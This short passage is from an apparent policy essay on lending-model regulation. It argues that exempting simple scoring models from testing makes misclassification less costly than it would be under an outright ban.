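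A regulator could save time by exempting the simplest models, such as a points table with six familiar features, from testing. It would still need a list of model classes or a size limit to define the exemption, and some lenders would still try to qualify by relabelling their models. But misclassifying a model would then lead to a missed or unnecessary test, whereas under a ban, the classification would determine whether the lender could use the model at all.
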